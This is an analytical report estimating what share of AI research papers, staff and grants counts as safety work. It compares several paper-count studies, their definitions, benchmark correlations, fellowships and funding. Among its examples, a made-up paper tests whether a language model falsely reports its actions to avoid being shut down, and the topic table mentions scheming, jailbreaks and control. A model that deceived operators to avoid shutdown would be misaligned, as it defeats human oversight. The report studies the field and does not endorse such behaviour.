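The two conference counts agree closely. Both give 1.5% for 2023. They give 4.2% and 4.0% for 2024, and 6.1% and 6.4% for 2025. One count comes from researchers who had a grant from BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety. The other is by Silva and Oduro, critics of the field who argue that it ignores racism against Black people. Since groups with such different sympathies got nearly the same results, neither is likely to have bent the numbers to suit its views.

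The agreement between the two counts is much weaker evidence that the classifiers are right. About 59% of the papers in the larger count come from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, so the two counts largely cover the same papers. Their totals for accepted papers at those conferences match exactly for 2020, 2022 and 2023. Both counts also used DeepSeek models to sort the same titles and abstracts into nearly the same classes.

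Suppose each classifier puts 10% of papers in the wrong class. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong about the same paper only 1% of the time (10% × 10%), and a paper they both labeled safety would very probably be a safety paper. But if they make exactly the same mistakes, the second classifier adds no information. The mistakes of related models with similar instructions probably overlap in part. For example, if DeepSeek's models tend to mistake some kind of ordinary language research for safety research, both counts will include that mistake.

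The comparison with Gemma is a better test because Gemma comes from another developer. But Gemma had the same instructions and abstracts, so the comparison couldn't reveal a problem with the definition, or a paper whose abstract exaggerates its relevance to safety. The human judge saw only the disagreements, so any paper that both models got wrong in the same way went unnoticed. A stronger check would have several people label a random sample of papers from the full text, without seeing the models' labels. Silva and Oduro plan to reclassify some papers from their full texts.

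### The jump between 2023 and 2024

In both conference counts, safety's share grew most sharply between 2023 and 2024. At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the total number of accepted papers grew by 35%. If safety papers had grown at the same rate, there would have been about 136 of them in 2024, but there were 370. At the ten conferences, the number of safety papers rose from 160 to 580.

The timing fits the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Research takes months to do and months more to get through review, so many projects started in 2023 would have reached a conference in 2024. Silva and Oduro also note that, by other accounts, AI safety gained institutional prominence in 2023.

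ETO also found an especially big jump, but in 2023. This is probably the same wave of research, since ETO dates each article by its earliest version. A paper that appeared on arXiv in 2023 and at a conference in 2024 counts towards 2023.

Some of the jump at the conferences may be due to a change of label. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a paper on inputs that fool a specialized image-recognition system counts as reliability, while one on inputs that fool a language model counts as safety. If a team spent 2021 attacking image classifiers and 2024 attacking chatbots, none of its 2021 papers would count as safety and all of its 2024 papers would, even though it had kept the same specialty and perhaps much the same motives. Many machine learning researchers moved to language models in those years, which would have raised the safety share even if nobody had become more interested in safety.

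That can't be the whole explanation, because ETO's definition includes both kinds of attack and its count also jumped. But it makes the conference figures a doubtful measure of how many researchers changed their priorities.

Since the jump, the share has kept growing by roughly two percentage points a year at the three conferences. The number of safety papers there rose from 370 in 2024 to 999 in 2026, even without NeurIPS.

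### Papers on generative AI

The highest shares come from a count that leaves out most of AI because it covers only generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and the like. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Ilan Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five AI companies or six American universities. They counted 1,178 of these as work on safety and reliability.

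They searched titles and abstracts for about two dozen words, including "safety" and "bias" but also "control", "testing" and "trust". Roughly half the papers contained at least one. An OpenAI model then checked those papers and rejected most.

Many papers had authors at several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues divided the credit. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. With the credit divided in this way, the shares are:

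Universities: 438 ÷ 3,578 ≈ 12%

Companies: 255 ÷ 1,527 ≈ 17%

Strauss and colleagues put the safety share at 12% of university papers and 16% of company papers. One of their tables lists 3,140 university papers and 1,272 company papers as "All Generative AI", but those totals leave out the safety papers. Dividing by them gives 14% and 20%, which are ratios of safety papers to other papers and are therefore higher than the true shares.

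These shares are higher than the others partly because the denominator normally excludes papers on topics such as robot arms or medical images. The definition of safety is also broad, covering privacy, security, bias and policy. Its testing category includes measuring what models can do, which many people would call capabilities research.

The company figure mostly describes one company, since Google and its subsidiary DeepMind account for 969 of the 1,527 papers. It also depends on what companies choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024 and thought competition might be part of the reason. If a company kept its capabilities research secret but continued to publish its safety research, its safety share would rise without it doing more safety work.

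### Why the counts differ

| Count | Papers covered | Years | Sense of "safety" | Safety papers | Pooled share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO, first edition | AI articles worldwide | 2017–2022 | Broad | about 30,000 | 2–2.5% |
| ETO, second edition | AI articles worldwide | 2018–2023 | Broad | about 45,000 | about 2% |
| ETO, newest data | AI articles worldwide | 2019–2024 | Broad | about 56,000 | about 3% |
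| Conference count | Three conferences | 2019–2026 | Narrow | 2,328 | 4.2% (8.3% in 2026) |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | Narrow | 2,182 | 3.1% (6.4% in 2025) |
| Strauss and colleagues, universities | Generative AI papers from six universities | 2020–March 2025 | Broad | 438 | 12% |
| Strauss and colleagues, companies | Generative AI papers from five companies | 2020–March 2025 | Broad | 255 | 17% |

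The conference count's share is higher than ETO's, despite the narrower definition, mainly because it runs to 2026. From 2019 to 2024, the period of ETO's newest data, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 were about safety:

585 ÷ 31,566 ≈ 1.9%

That is lower than ETO's 3% for the same years, as expected from a narrower definition. If safety research has also grown quickly in the rest of AI since 2024, when ETO's data end, the worldwide share could now be well above 3%, but none of these counts can confirm that.

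The share also depends on which papers are counted. Silva and Oduro's combined category of safety and ethics, which is closer to the broad sense of safety, made up about 6% of papers at the machine learning and language conferences from 2020 to 2024. That is roughly twice ETO's worldwide share for nearly the same period. The definitions don't match exactly, since the 6% includes privacy research, most of which ETO leaves out, and excludes most work on reliability and explainability, which ETO counts. Even so, safety in the broad sense seems to be considerably more common at leading conferences than in AI research generally.

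ETO's data show the same pattern, using one definition throughout. Safety makes up 1.5% of China's AI articles but 4.1% of those from Tsinghua University, one of its top universities. It makes up 4.5% of American articles but 7.0% of Microsoft's. This matters when comparing publication shares with the surveys by AI Impacts and by Zhang and colleagues, which drew their respondents from leading conferences. The conference shares cover work by those researchers and their peers, while the worldwide share also includes work by many people neither survey would have contacted.

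*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) provides a second classification of the same papers, which helps show how much the definition of safety matters. Its definition is wider and includes robustness and explainability. Roytburg and Miller searched conference papers for safety and ethics keywords and used a language model to remove irrelevant results, which left 6,442 papers. They then compared the numbers of safety and ethics keywords in each paper, and classified 2,874 as purely about safety, 2,959 as purely about ethics, and 609 as about both.

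Silva and Oduro found 4,317 of these papers in their own collection and compared the labels. The labels matched for 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had put under ethics, but for only 27% of the 1,882 they had put under safety. Silva and Oduro had put 31% of those 1,882 under reliability, 10% under ethics, and 32% under general machine learning. Many of the general machine learning papers used safety terms in another sense, for instance to describe a program that learns cautiously.

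Under the wide definition, 2,226 of the 4,317 papers are about safety or explainability, while about 680 are safety papers under the narrow one. The wide count is more than three times the narrow count for the same abstracts. The true effect of the definition is probably somewhat smaller, because the comparison leaves out any papers that Silva and Oduro counted as safety but the keyword search missed.

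## What counts as safety work

The wide and narrow counts of conference papers differ mostly because some teams count a few large research areas, such as robustness and explainability, as safety and others don't.

### Three sets of rules

ETO wrote its own definition, which staff tried on real articles and revised several times. It counts research on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment, and monitoring and control. It also counts tests of AI systems under working conditions, training for their users, and systems that work well alongside people. It usually leaves out research on protecting private data during training, arguments about what fairness means, research agendas, and studies of AI research itself, such as surveys and paper counts. Policy papers are unlikely to count, because most aim to change developers' incentives rather than the systems. If an article's relevance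 is unclear, ETO leaves it out.

This definition is broad, but it excludes some work on catastrophic risk, so frontier safety research isn't simply a subset of what ETO counts. ETO counts only side effects that follow directly from what an AI system does, so an article on how widespread use of AI might eventually destabilize governments wouldn't qualify. The rule against research agendas would probably also exclude *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that, according to Roytburg and Miller, turned philosophers' worries about advanced AI into a program of technical research.

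Silva and Oduro count only work on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. They are critics of this definition, but chose it because the big AI companies use something similar in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would make them restrict a model. Several of their rules divide a subject between safety and ethics. Interpretability research counts as safety if it gives general insight into how models work, even very small ones, but explaining a decision to someone whose loan application failed counts as ethics. Methods for keeping training data private count as ethics, while attacks that extract private data from a large language model count as safety. Work on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a safety problem of advanced models.

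Roytburg and Miller define safety work broadly, including robustness and explainability as well as alignment and catastrophic risk. They label papers using two keyword lists, one with 114 safety terms and one with 102 ethics terms. Since the safety list includes "testing" and "validation", a fairness paper could be labeled as both safety and ethics just because its abstract mentions testing the method.

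Of the 102,329 papers Roytburg and Miller searched, they labeled 2.8% as purely about safety. That is slightly less than Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, even though Roytburg and Miller used a much wider definition. One reason is that Roytburg and Miller included workshops and demonstrations, and had no NeurIPS or ICML papers from 2025, when safety's share was highest.

The keyword search also seems to have missed many safety papers. Silva and Oduro's first stage kept 3,172 safety papers, but only about 680 of them appear in both collections. The missing conferences can't explain the whole gap. Roytburg and Miller tested their keywords, which caught 68 of 75 known safety papers. But they took those 75 papers from the same surveys that had supplied the keywords, so the test was too easy.

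Two broad counts can also reach nearly the same total with different papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* (undated) describes a search by Autumn Toney and Emelia Probasco for research on "trustworthy AI", using keywords from a risk framework by the US standards agency NIST. They found 18 clusters of related articles, containing 29,858 articles from five years. ETO's safety classifier found about 30,000 over a similar period. But privacy is one of the main topics in the 18 clusters, and ETO's safety definition mostly excludes it. A cluster also needed only a quarter of its articles to match the keywords, so the 29,858 may include many articles on other subjects.

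### Four papers under each definition

Four made-up papers show what the rules do in practice.

- A fairness algorithm corrects ethnic bias in a loan-scoring program.
- An image defense protects a program that recognizes road signs against tiny changes to the pixels, invisible to people, that would make it mistake one sign for another.
- A preference method has people pick the better of two chatbot answers, and trains the chatbot to give more answers like the ones they picked.
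- A deception test checks whether a language model gives false reports of its own actions when a true report would lead its operators to shut it down.

| Paper | ETO | Silva and Oduro | Roytburg and Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness algorithm | Safety | Ethics | Ethics |
| Image defense | Safety | Reliability | Safety |
| Preference method | Safety | Safety | Safety |
| Deception test | Safety | Safety | Safety |

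ETO would count all four papers, Roytburg and Miller three, and Silva and Oduro two.

The preference method is classed as safety in every column, but whether a paper on it counts can depend on how the paper presents the method. ETO's rules make an article less likely to count if it presents higher benchmark scores as the main evidence of its value. Silva and Oduro drop papers in which safety is only a side note. A paper that presents the method as a way to make chatbots less harmful would probably count, but one that presents it as a way to make them more helpful might not.

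### What the safety papers are about

Silva and Oduro gave each of their 2,182 safety papers one main topic.

| Topic | What it involves | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explaining what happens inside a model | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | Training a model to behave as intended | 398 | 18.2% |
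| Adversarial robustness | Making a model resist misleading inputs | 127 | 5.8% |
| Safeguards | Filters and other barriers to harmful use | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI on tasks people can't easily check | 113 | 5.2% |
| Harm and trustworthiness evaluations | Testing for harmful, biased or unreliable output | 91 | 4.2% |
| Agent foundations | Mathematical theory of goal-directed systems | 37 | 1.7% |
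| Scheming and deception | Whether models mislead people to pursue hidden goals | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Whether models could help with, say, cyberattacks | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control | Keeping AI safe to use even if it works against its operators | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biorisk | Misuse of AI to make biological weapons | 1 | 0.05% |
| Everything else | Including monitoring, policy and auditing | 81 | 3.7% |

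Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the papers. The four topics closest to catastrophic risk (scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, control, and biorisk) account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. In the count of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS papers, they account for 101 of 2,328, or 4.3%. That count also covers 2026, which may explain part of the difference, since most of these topics are new.

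The figure of 28 understates how much research bears on catastrophe, because each paper is counted under only one main topic. A paper that looks inside a model for signs of deception could easily be counted as interpretability instead. Work on scalable oversight is largely about supervising systems more capable than their human supervisors, which is a problem of keeping control. Some of this work also never goes to a main conference. Even so, very few conference papers deal directly with the dangers that feature most in public warnings about AI.

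Work on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while work on attacking, constraining or testing them rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations stayed tiny, with about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025. Silva and Oduro report that it almost disappeared, but its share fell from 17.6% of just 34 safety papers to 0.6% because other topics grew.

### Safety research that improves capabilities

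Preference training can make a chatbot less abusive, but it also makes the chatbot more useful and easier to sell. If much safety research is like this, counts of safety research include work that companies would have done anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested this suspicion on safety benchmarks. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, so the criticism came from inside the field.

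The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined each model's scores into one capability score using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale along which the models differ most. This scale accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then calculated the correlation between the models' capability ranking and their safety ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are in the same order, 0 means they have no relationship, and −1 means they are in reverse order.

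| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in oversight research | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
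| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability, so a company could raise its scores on them just by building a bigger model. Ren and colleagues call it "safetywashing" when people present such gains as progress in safety. On the benchmarks with negative correlations, more capable models did worse.

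These results don't follow the usual boundaries of the field. All three definitions count preference training as safety, though it looks a lot like capabilities research, and the narrow definition excludes fairness, which mostly doesn't. For image defenses, the correlation with general accuracy depended on the test. It was 0.98 for a benchmark of naturally confusing photographs and −0.42 for resistance to deliberately altered pixels.

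Removing all the papers in the suspect areas, alignment training and scalable oversight, wouldn't change the count very much. Silva and Oduro's total would fall from 2,182 to 1,671, and safety's share from 3.1% to 2.4%. Excluding them all is surely too harsh, since some of those papers do improve safety. But Ren and colleagues couldn't test interpretability, the largest topic, because it had no well-established benchmarks.

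One objection to Ren and colleagues' method is that the more capable models may also have had more safety training. In that case a benchmark could track capability even though safety researchers had produced the improvement. This can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations with capability were still 0.64 for MT-Bench and 0.70 for TruthfulQA in base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into chatbots.

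Another objection is that a research team can test one model before and after applying its method, which keeps general capability roughly fixed. A benchmark that is useless for comparing different models might work well for this. Ren and colleagues accept the point but say that researchers have often ignored norms about how to use a benchmark once it became popular.

Later work gives more reason to think that safety research makes a difference of its own. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reviews the failures of AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It concludes that safety and capability improve only partly together, and that safety training made agents much less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) cites a comparison of 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks, which found little agreement between the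 benchmarks. If all four had mainly measured general capability, they should have ranked the models in much the same order. But the benchmarks could also disagree because some of them are bad.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found other problems. Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 tested only for known dangers with preset triggers, and 166 relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm. On most of the others, a chatbot that swears at someone could get the same score as one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Growth in the number of safety papers is therefore evidence of more effort by researchers, but not of how much safer AI systems have become.

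Relabeling can also distort the paper counts, because the classifiers read only titles and abstracts. Ren and colleagues suggest that some researchers describe capabilities work as safety to appeal to funders, and that people treat almost anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. This is plausible, but they don't estimate how often it happens.

### Harm to people now

Silva and Oduro think the narrow definition leaves out people AI already harms. By their count, only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities.

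Part of this follows from their own rules, which, as they acknowledge, put most work on social bias in the ethics class. So they also checked how papers describe racial harm, regardless of class. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. Some of the others studied safety measures themselves, and found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models less toxic, harm speakers of African American English in particular. These papers still presented the harm as an ethics problem.

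Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also want a broad definition, but for different reasons. They argue that equating safety with existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons, gives the public a false picture of the field, and makes people who doubt the extinction arguments resist safety measures in general. To show that the field is wider than that, they searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research in November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. Of the eight types of risk they found, noise and outliers in data was the most common, and undesirable behavior, which includes existential risk, was the least.

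The search method made this result likely. Papers had to contain a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" is a standard word in research on noisy data. The review also left out online forums and most work without peer review, where much of the writing on existential risk appears, as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh point out. Their review shows that a lot of research outside frontier safety is explicitly about making AI safe, but it can't show what proportion of the field that research makes up.

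Including ethics would roughly triple the count. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 frontier safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers, which together make up 9.2% of the papers at the ten conferences they studied.

A defender of the narrow count can agree that bias is a serious harm and still want a separate figure for it. Nearly all the recent growth has been in frontier safety, while ethics has stayed at 5 to 7% of papers. A single total would hide this, and someone who mainly cares about discrimination would wrongly conclude that research on it was growing quickly. Roytburg and Miller describe another argument against combining the fields, which is that engineers find many recommendations from ethics research too vague to build into a system. But how useful the research is has no bearing on whether the harm it studies is a safety problem.

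Whether a paper counts as safety work depends partly on who wrote it. Roytburg and Miller point out that ethics researchers study "transparency" and safety researchers study "interpretability", though both are trying to make opaque models easier to understand. When two groups use different words for similar problems, a count based on abstracts partly measures which group the authors belong to. Among authors with at least two papers, 83% of collaborations stayed within one group, but about half of those authors had used terms from both lists.

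### Counting only catastrophic risk

Some people would make the definition even narrower. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that other problems will stop mattering once everyone is dead. They also quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who said bias and discrimination are a less serious threat than the possibility of machines replacing humans as the dominant intelligence. If extinction is possible within decades, people need to know how much research is aimed at preventing it, and they can't learn that from a total that includes work on loan-scoring programs.

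Under the strictest definition, only the 28 papers on the four topics most closely related to catastrophe would count as safety work. They make up 0.04% of the 69,290 papers at the ten conferences.

Critics reply that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from work on harms that are already happening, mostly to people with little power. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. Like Tegmark's and Hinton's remarks, it is about priorities. Someone can believe extinction is the worst danger and still count a defense for driverless cars as safety research, just as a cancer researcher can count work on broken legs as medicine.

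In practice, research doesn't divide neatly by the size of the disaster it might prevent. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh note that adversarial robustness and corrigibility (whether a system lets people correct it or switch it off) matter for present systems as well as hypothetical future ones. A method for reading a model's internal states might help debug a chatbot this year and help detect a dangerous plan in ten years. The strict count leaves out all such work, so it is best read as the number of papers that are openly and mainly about catastrophe.

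### Which definition fits the surveys

The surveys' definitions don't exactly match any of the counts. The 2019 definition covers frontier safety, reliability and explainability, but not most of ethics. The 2023 definition includes more of ethics and policy, but it requires safety work to improve safety beyond what better capabilities would anyway, which is very close to the test that Ren and colleagues applied. Respondents who read the 2023 definition carefully would have left out some preference training and robustness work.

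Silva and Oduro's 69,290 papers can be used to compare definitions while keeping everything else the same. They don't say how many papers they classed as reliability and explainability, but their comparison with Roytburg and Miller allows a rough estimate for reliability. Of the papers Roytburg and Miller had labeled as safety or explainability, Silva and Oduro classed 736 as reliability and 580 as safety. If that ratio held throughout, there would be about 2,800 reliability papers based on the safety papers left after their second stage, or about 4,000 based on those left after their first. The keyword search makes this estimate shaky.

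| What counts as safety | Papers, 2020–2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the four topics closest to catastrophe | 28 | 0.04% |
| Frontier safety, without alignment training and scalable oversight | 1,671 | 2.4% |
| Frontier safety | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Frontier safety and reliability (estimate) | 5,000–6,200 | 7–9% |
| Frontier safety and ethics | 6,408 | 9.2% |
| Frontier safety, ethics and reliability (estimate) | 9,200–10,400 | 13–15% |

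The 2019 definition best fits the row with 7 to 9%. The 2023 definition probably falls between that row and the last one, after excluding work that fails the test about capabilities. So for researchers who answered the surveys with these definitions in mind, safety's share of papers at leading conferences was probably two to four times as large as the narrow counts suggest. That narrows the gap, but even under the widest definition, more than five in six papers are about something else. The surveys never asked what share respondents wanted, so we can't conclude from a wider definition that they already have it.

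For respondents who had only catastrophic risk in mind, the gap is far larger than the usual figures show. If they wanted just 1% of these papers to deal directly with catastrophe, they wanted about 690, roughly 25 times as many as Silva and Oduro found.

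## People, training and grants

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to a public count of staff at the organizations that employ them. The true number is probably higher, and researchers outside those organizations write most of the safety papers at leading conferences. Grants for safety work may more than triple between 2025 and 2026. Several funders and recipients of these grants say experienced staff are now harder to find than funding.

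### Full-time staff

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a forum post that updates an estimate from 2022, estimates that 604 full-time equivalents work at 67 technical safety research organizations and 500 at 49 organizations working on policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent. The compiler listed every safety organization they could find, looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and guessed its number intuitively.

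Big companies are the hardest to count this way. The compiler included only teams that work full-time on technical safety or interpretability, so an engineer who spends one day a week on safety isn't counted. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the list had 30. Another noticed that the list included Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. A reader of a second copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought it was missing dozens of organizations that do at least some safety work.

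The growth rates are shakier than the total. The post gives 21% a year for technical staff, but it assumes that every organization has had its present headcount since the day it opened. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers therefore appear in the data from 2010, when the company was founded. This makes the past look too big and growth too slow. The two estimates made at the time give a faster rate. The 2022 one was 400 people, technical and non-technical together, so the yearly growth factor is

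(1,100 ÷ 400)^(1/3) ≈ 1.40

or 40% a year. That rate is probably too high, because the 2025 search also picked up older organizations that the 2022 search had missed.

A newer count may settle some of this. In spring 2026 a contractor tried to find the staff and spending of every safety organization for MATS, which runs a large fellowship program for new safety researchers. MATS has not yet published the results, but the contractor's *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describe the difficulties. One man was listed in senior positions at four organizations, so adding up staff pages would count him four times. Contractors don't appear on staff pages. Some organizations work only partly on AI. Non-Trivial, for example, supports young researchers working on global problems and puts perhaps 10 to 25% of its effort into AI risk.

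### One headcount, several ratios

Whether 600 technical safety researchers is a lot depends on how many AI researchers there are. Nobody has a reliable worldwide count, but some partial totals are available.

The comments under the post suggest OpenAI's staff, about 3,000 people:

600 ÷ 3,000 = 20%

This is a poor comparison, because most of the 600 don't work at OpenAI and many of the 3,000 don't do research. A better one is the roughly 20,000 authors from 2022 whom Grace and colleagues contacted for their survey:

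600 ÷ 20,000 = 3%

But the headcount is from 2025, and the field had grown by then. The three main machine learning conferences accepted 2.45 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors rose as fast, the 20,000 became about 49,000:

600 ÷ 49,000 ≈ 1.2%

The numerator is uncertain too. One commenter noticed that the post had revised its figures for past years upward, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50 to 100%. The compiler replied that a change of method explained some of the revisions. A wiki page, *Safety Research & Resources*, cites a much larger estimate by the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks if academics and company researchers are included. Here are the ratios for 600 people, 1,200, and 3,000 as one reading of "several thousand".

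| Compared with | Total | 600 people | 1,200 people | 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors at leading venues, 2022 | 20,000 | 3% | 6% | 15% |
| The same group, scaled up to 2025 | 49,000 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 6% |
| AI authors emailed for the UCL survey, 2024 | 99,516 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 3% |

The middle row fits the surveys best because it covers roughly the population they sampled, in the year of the headcount. The percentages are ratios rather than true shares, because some safety staff never publish at these venues, and because authors are counted as individuals while safety staff are counted as full-time equivalents. If the average author spent only half their time on AI research, every percentage in the table would double.

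Readers of the post also disagreed about whether 1,100 people is a small number for this kind of problem. One pointed out that Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time-equivalent green jobs in 2023. The compiler answered that a few thousand focused people have been enough to make progress on major technical problems before, and that, at the extremes, the Apollo program took about 400,000 people and the law of gravitation took one.

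### Who writes the safety papers

In 2025, 6.1% of papers at the three conferences were about safety, well above the 1.2 to 2.4% for safety staff in the middle row. Most of the difference seems to come from authors who don't work for safety organizations, though safety staff might also publish more than other people.

The conference count searched the safety papers' first pages and acknowledgments for a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. A language model then checked whether each match was a real connection or just a mention. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a connection. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available text had one, or 16%.

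| | 2019 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a listed organization or funder | 5 | 150 | 145 |
| Other safety papers | 4 | 804 | 800 |
| All | 9 | 954 | 945 |

Papers with no such connection account for 800 ÷ 945, or about 85%, of the growth. The search missed an estimated 10% of affiliations, but correcting for that would raise the 2026 share only to about 17%. The list is a bigger concern, because a university group that works only on safety counts as an outsider if it isn't on it.

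If each of the 804 papers took half a person-year of work, these outsiders would add up to about 400 full-time equivalents, equal to two thirds of the whole technical headcount. Hardly any of them would appear on a safety organization's staff page. The half-year is a guess, but any reasonable guess would give a large total.

Hundreds of safety papers a year now come from people in ordinary AI research jobs. So although 70% of researchers want more safety research and few do it, the reason isn't that the work is confined to a small group of specialists.

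Among the papers with a connection, MATS led the most (48), followed by the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). Mila's total is somewhat inflated, because the model too readily classified universities and nonprofits as leading a paper. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 papers, so its staff often help with research that others lead.

### Fellowships

Newcomers usually enter safety organizations through a fellowship, spending a few months on a research project with an experienced mentor. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Its autumn 2026 program lasts ten weeks, and MATS pays each fellow $5,000 a month, provides $8,000 a month for computing power, and covers housing, meals and travel.

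Getting in is hard. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* follows the people who applied for summer 2026.

| Stage | People left | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a first screening by a language model | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test task or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Made at least one mentor's ranking | 189 | 8.6% |
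| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

MATS's first screening removed the one applicant in ten who clearly fell below a minimum standard. The largest cut came next, when MATS scored applicants on research skills, technical ability and soft skills, and passed on about as many as the mentors had time to review. The 1,187 people cut at that stage had scored lower than others, but MATS hadn't judged them unfit for safety research. For each offer MATS made, about 16 applicants had met the minimum standard, though that standard may not be very demanding.

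Other programs are at least as selective. Pivotal, which prepares people for research and policy careers, typically accepts around 3% of applicants and says similar programs accept 1 to 5%. These rates exaggerate the shortage of places somewhat, because the same person can apply to Pivotal, MATS and SPAR (another mentoring program) in one year and be rejected by all three.

AI companies also run fellowships. More than 200 people have been through Anthropic's four-month program since early 2025, and over 65% of them have published work from it. OpenAI started a pilot program for outside researchers in September 2026.

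Most fellows seem to stay in the field. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026) quotes the head of MATS's biggest funder as saying that over 80% of MATS alumni report working full-time in AI safety and security. Over 35% of past Anthropic fellows joined the company to work on safety. Neither figure measures how many of these people would have gone into safety anyway. MATS accepts about one in 18 applicants, so the people it accepts probably had good prospects without it.

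MATS began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff, after a $250,000 grant in 2019, and is now moving to three cohorts a year. At 120 fellows each, and with 80% staying, that would send about 290 people a year into safety work:

3 × 120 × 80% ≈ 290

This figure, from a single program, equals 26% of the 2025 headcount of 1,100. If the alumni find jobs at that rate, either the field must be growing much faster than the 21% a year given in the post, or many of them are going to places not included in the headcount.

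### Grants in 2025 and 2026

Private donors pay for much of the work outside companies. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people who want to give or receive grants, has estimates for nine of these donors in both years.

| Funder | 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
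| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 |

On these figures, grants will grow to 3.3 times their 2025 level in one year. Hazell, who made grants at Coefficient until early 2026, also expected the total to pass $1 billion this year.

The estimates are rough, though, and several could overstate the growth. Coefficient (called Open Philanthropy until recently) funds many causes, and the $400 million includes only the AI safety grants it made public. For Longview, which mainly advises rich donors, the Bulletin doubled the $177 million rise in the total on Longview's website between the new year and June, assuming the total would rise as much in the second half of the year. Some money is also counted twice, for instance when Coefficient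 gives to BlueDot and BlueDot makes grants of its own.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the clearest case of new money from an AI company. It gave nothing to safety in 2025, and its expected $250 million accounts for about a fifth of the increase across all nine funders. But that budget is for "AI resilience", which includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as the safety of models, so a lot of it may go to work that would not appear in any count of safety papers. The foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success, so a slowdown in AI development, which some safety researchers want, could leave it with less to give.

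Coefficient still provides most of the nine funders' total, with 74% in 2025 and 56% of the 2026 estimate. But it doesn't fund most published safety research, at least directly. Its old name, Open Philanthropy, appears in the acknowledgments of 120 (5%) of the about 2,300 safety papers in the conference count. The next funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, appears in ten. Universities, companies and government science agencies, which the Bulletin leaves out, presumably funded most of the other papers.

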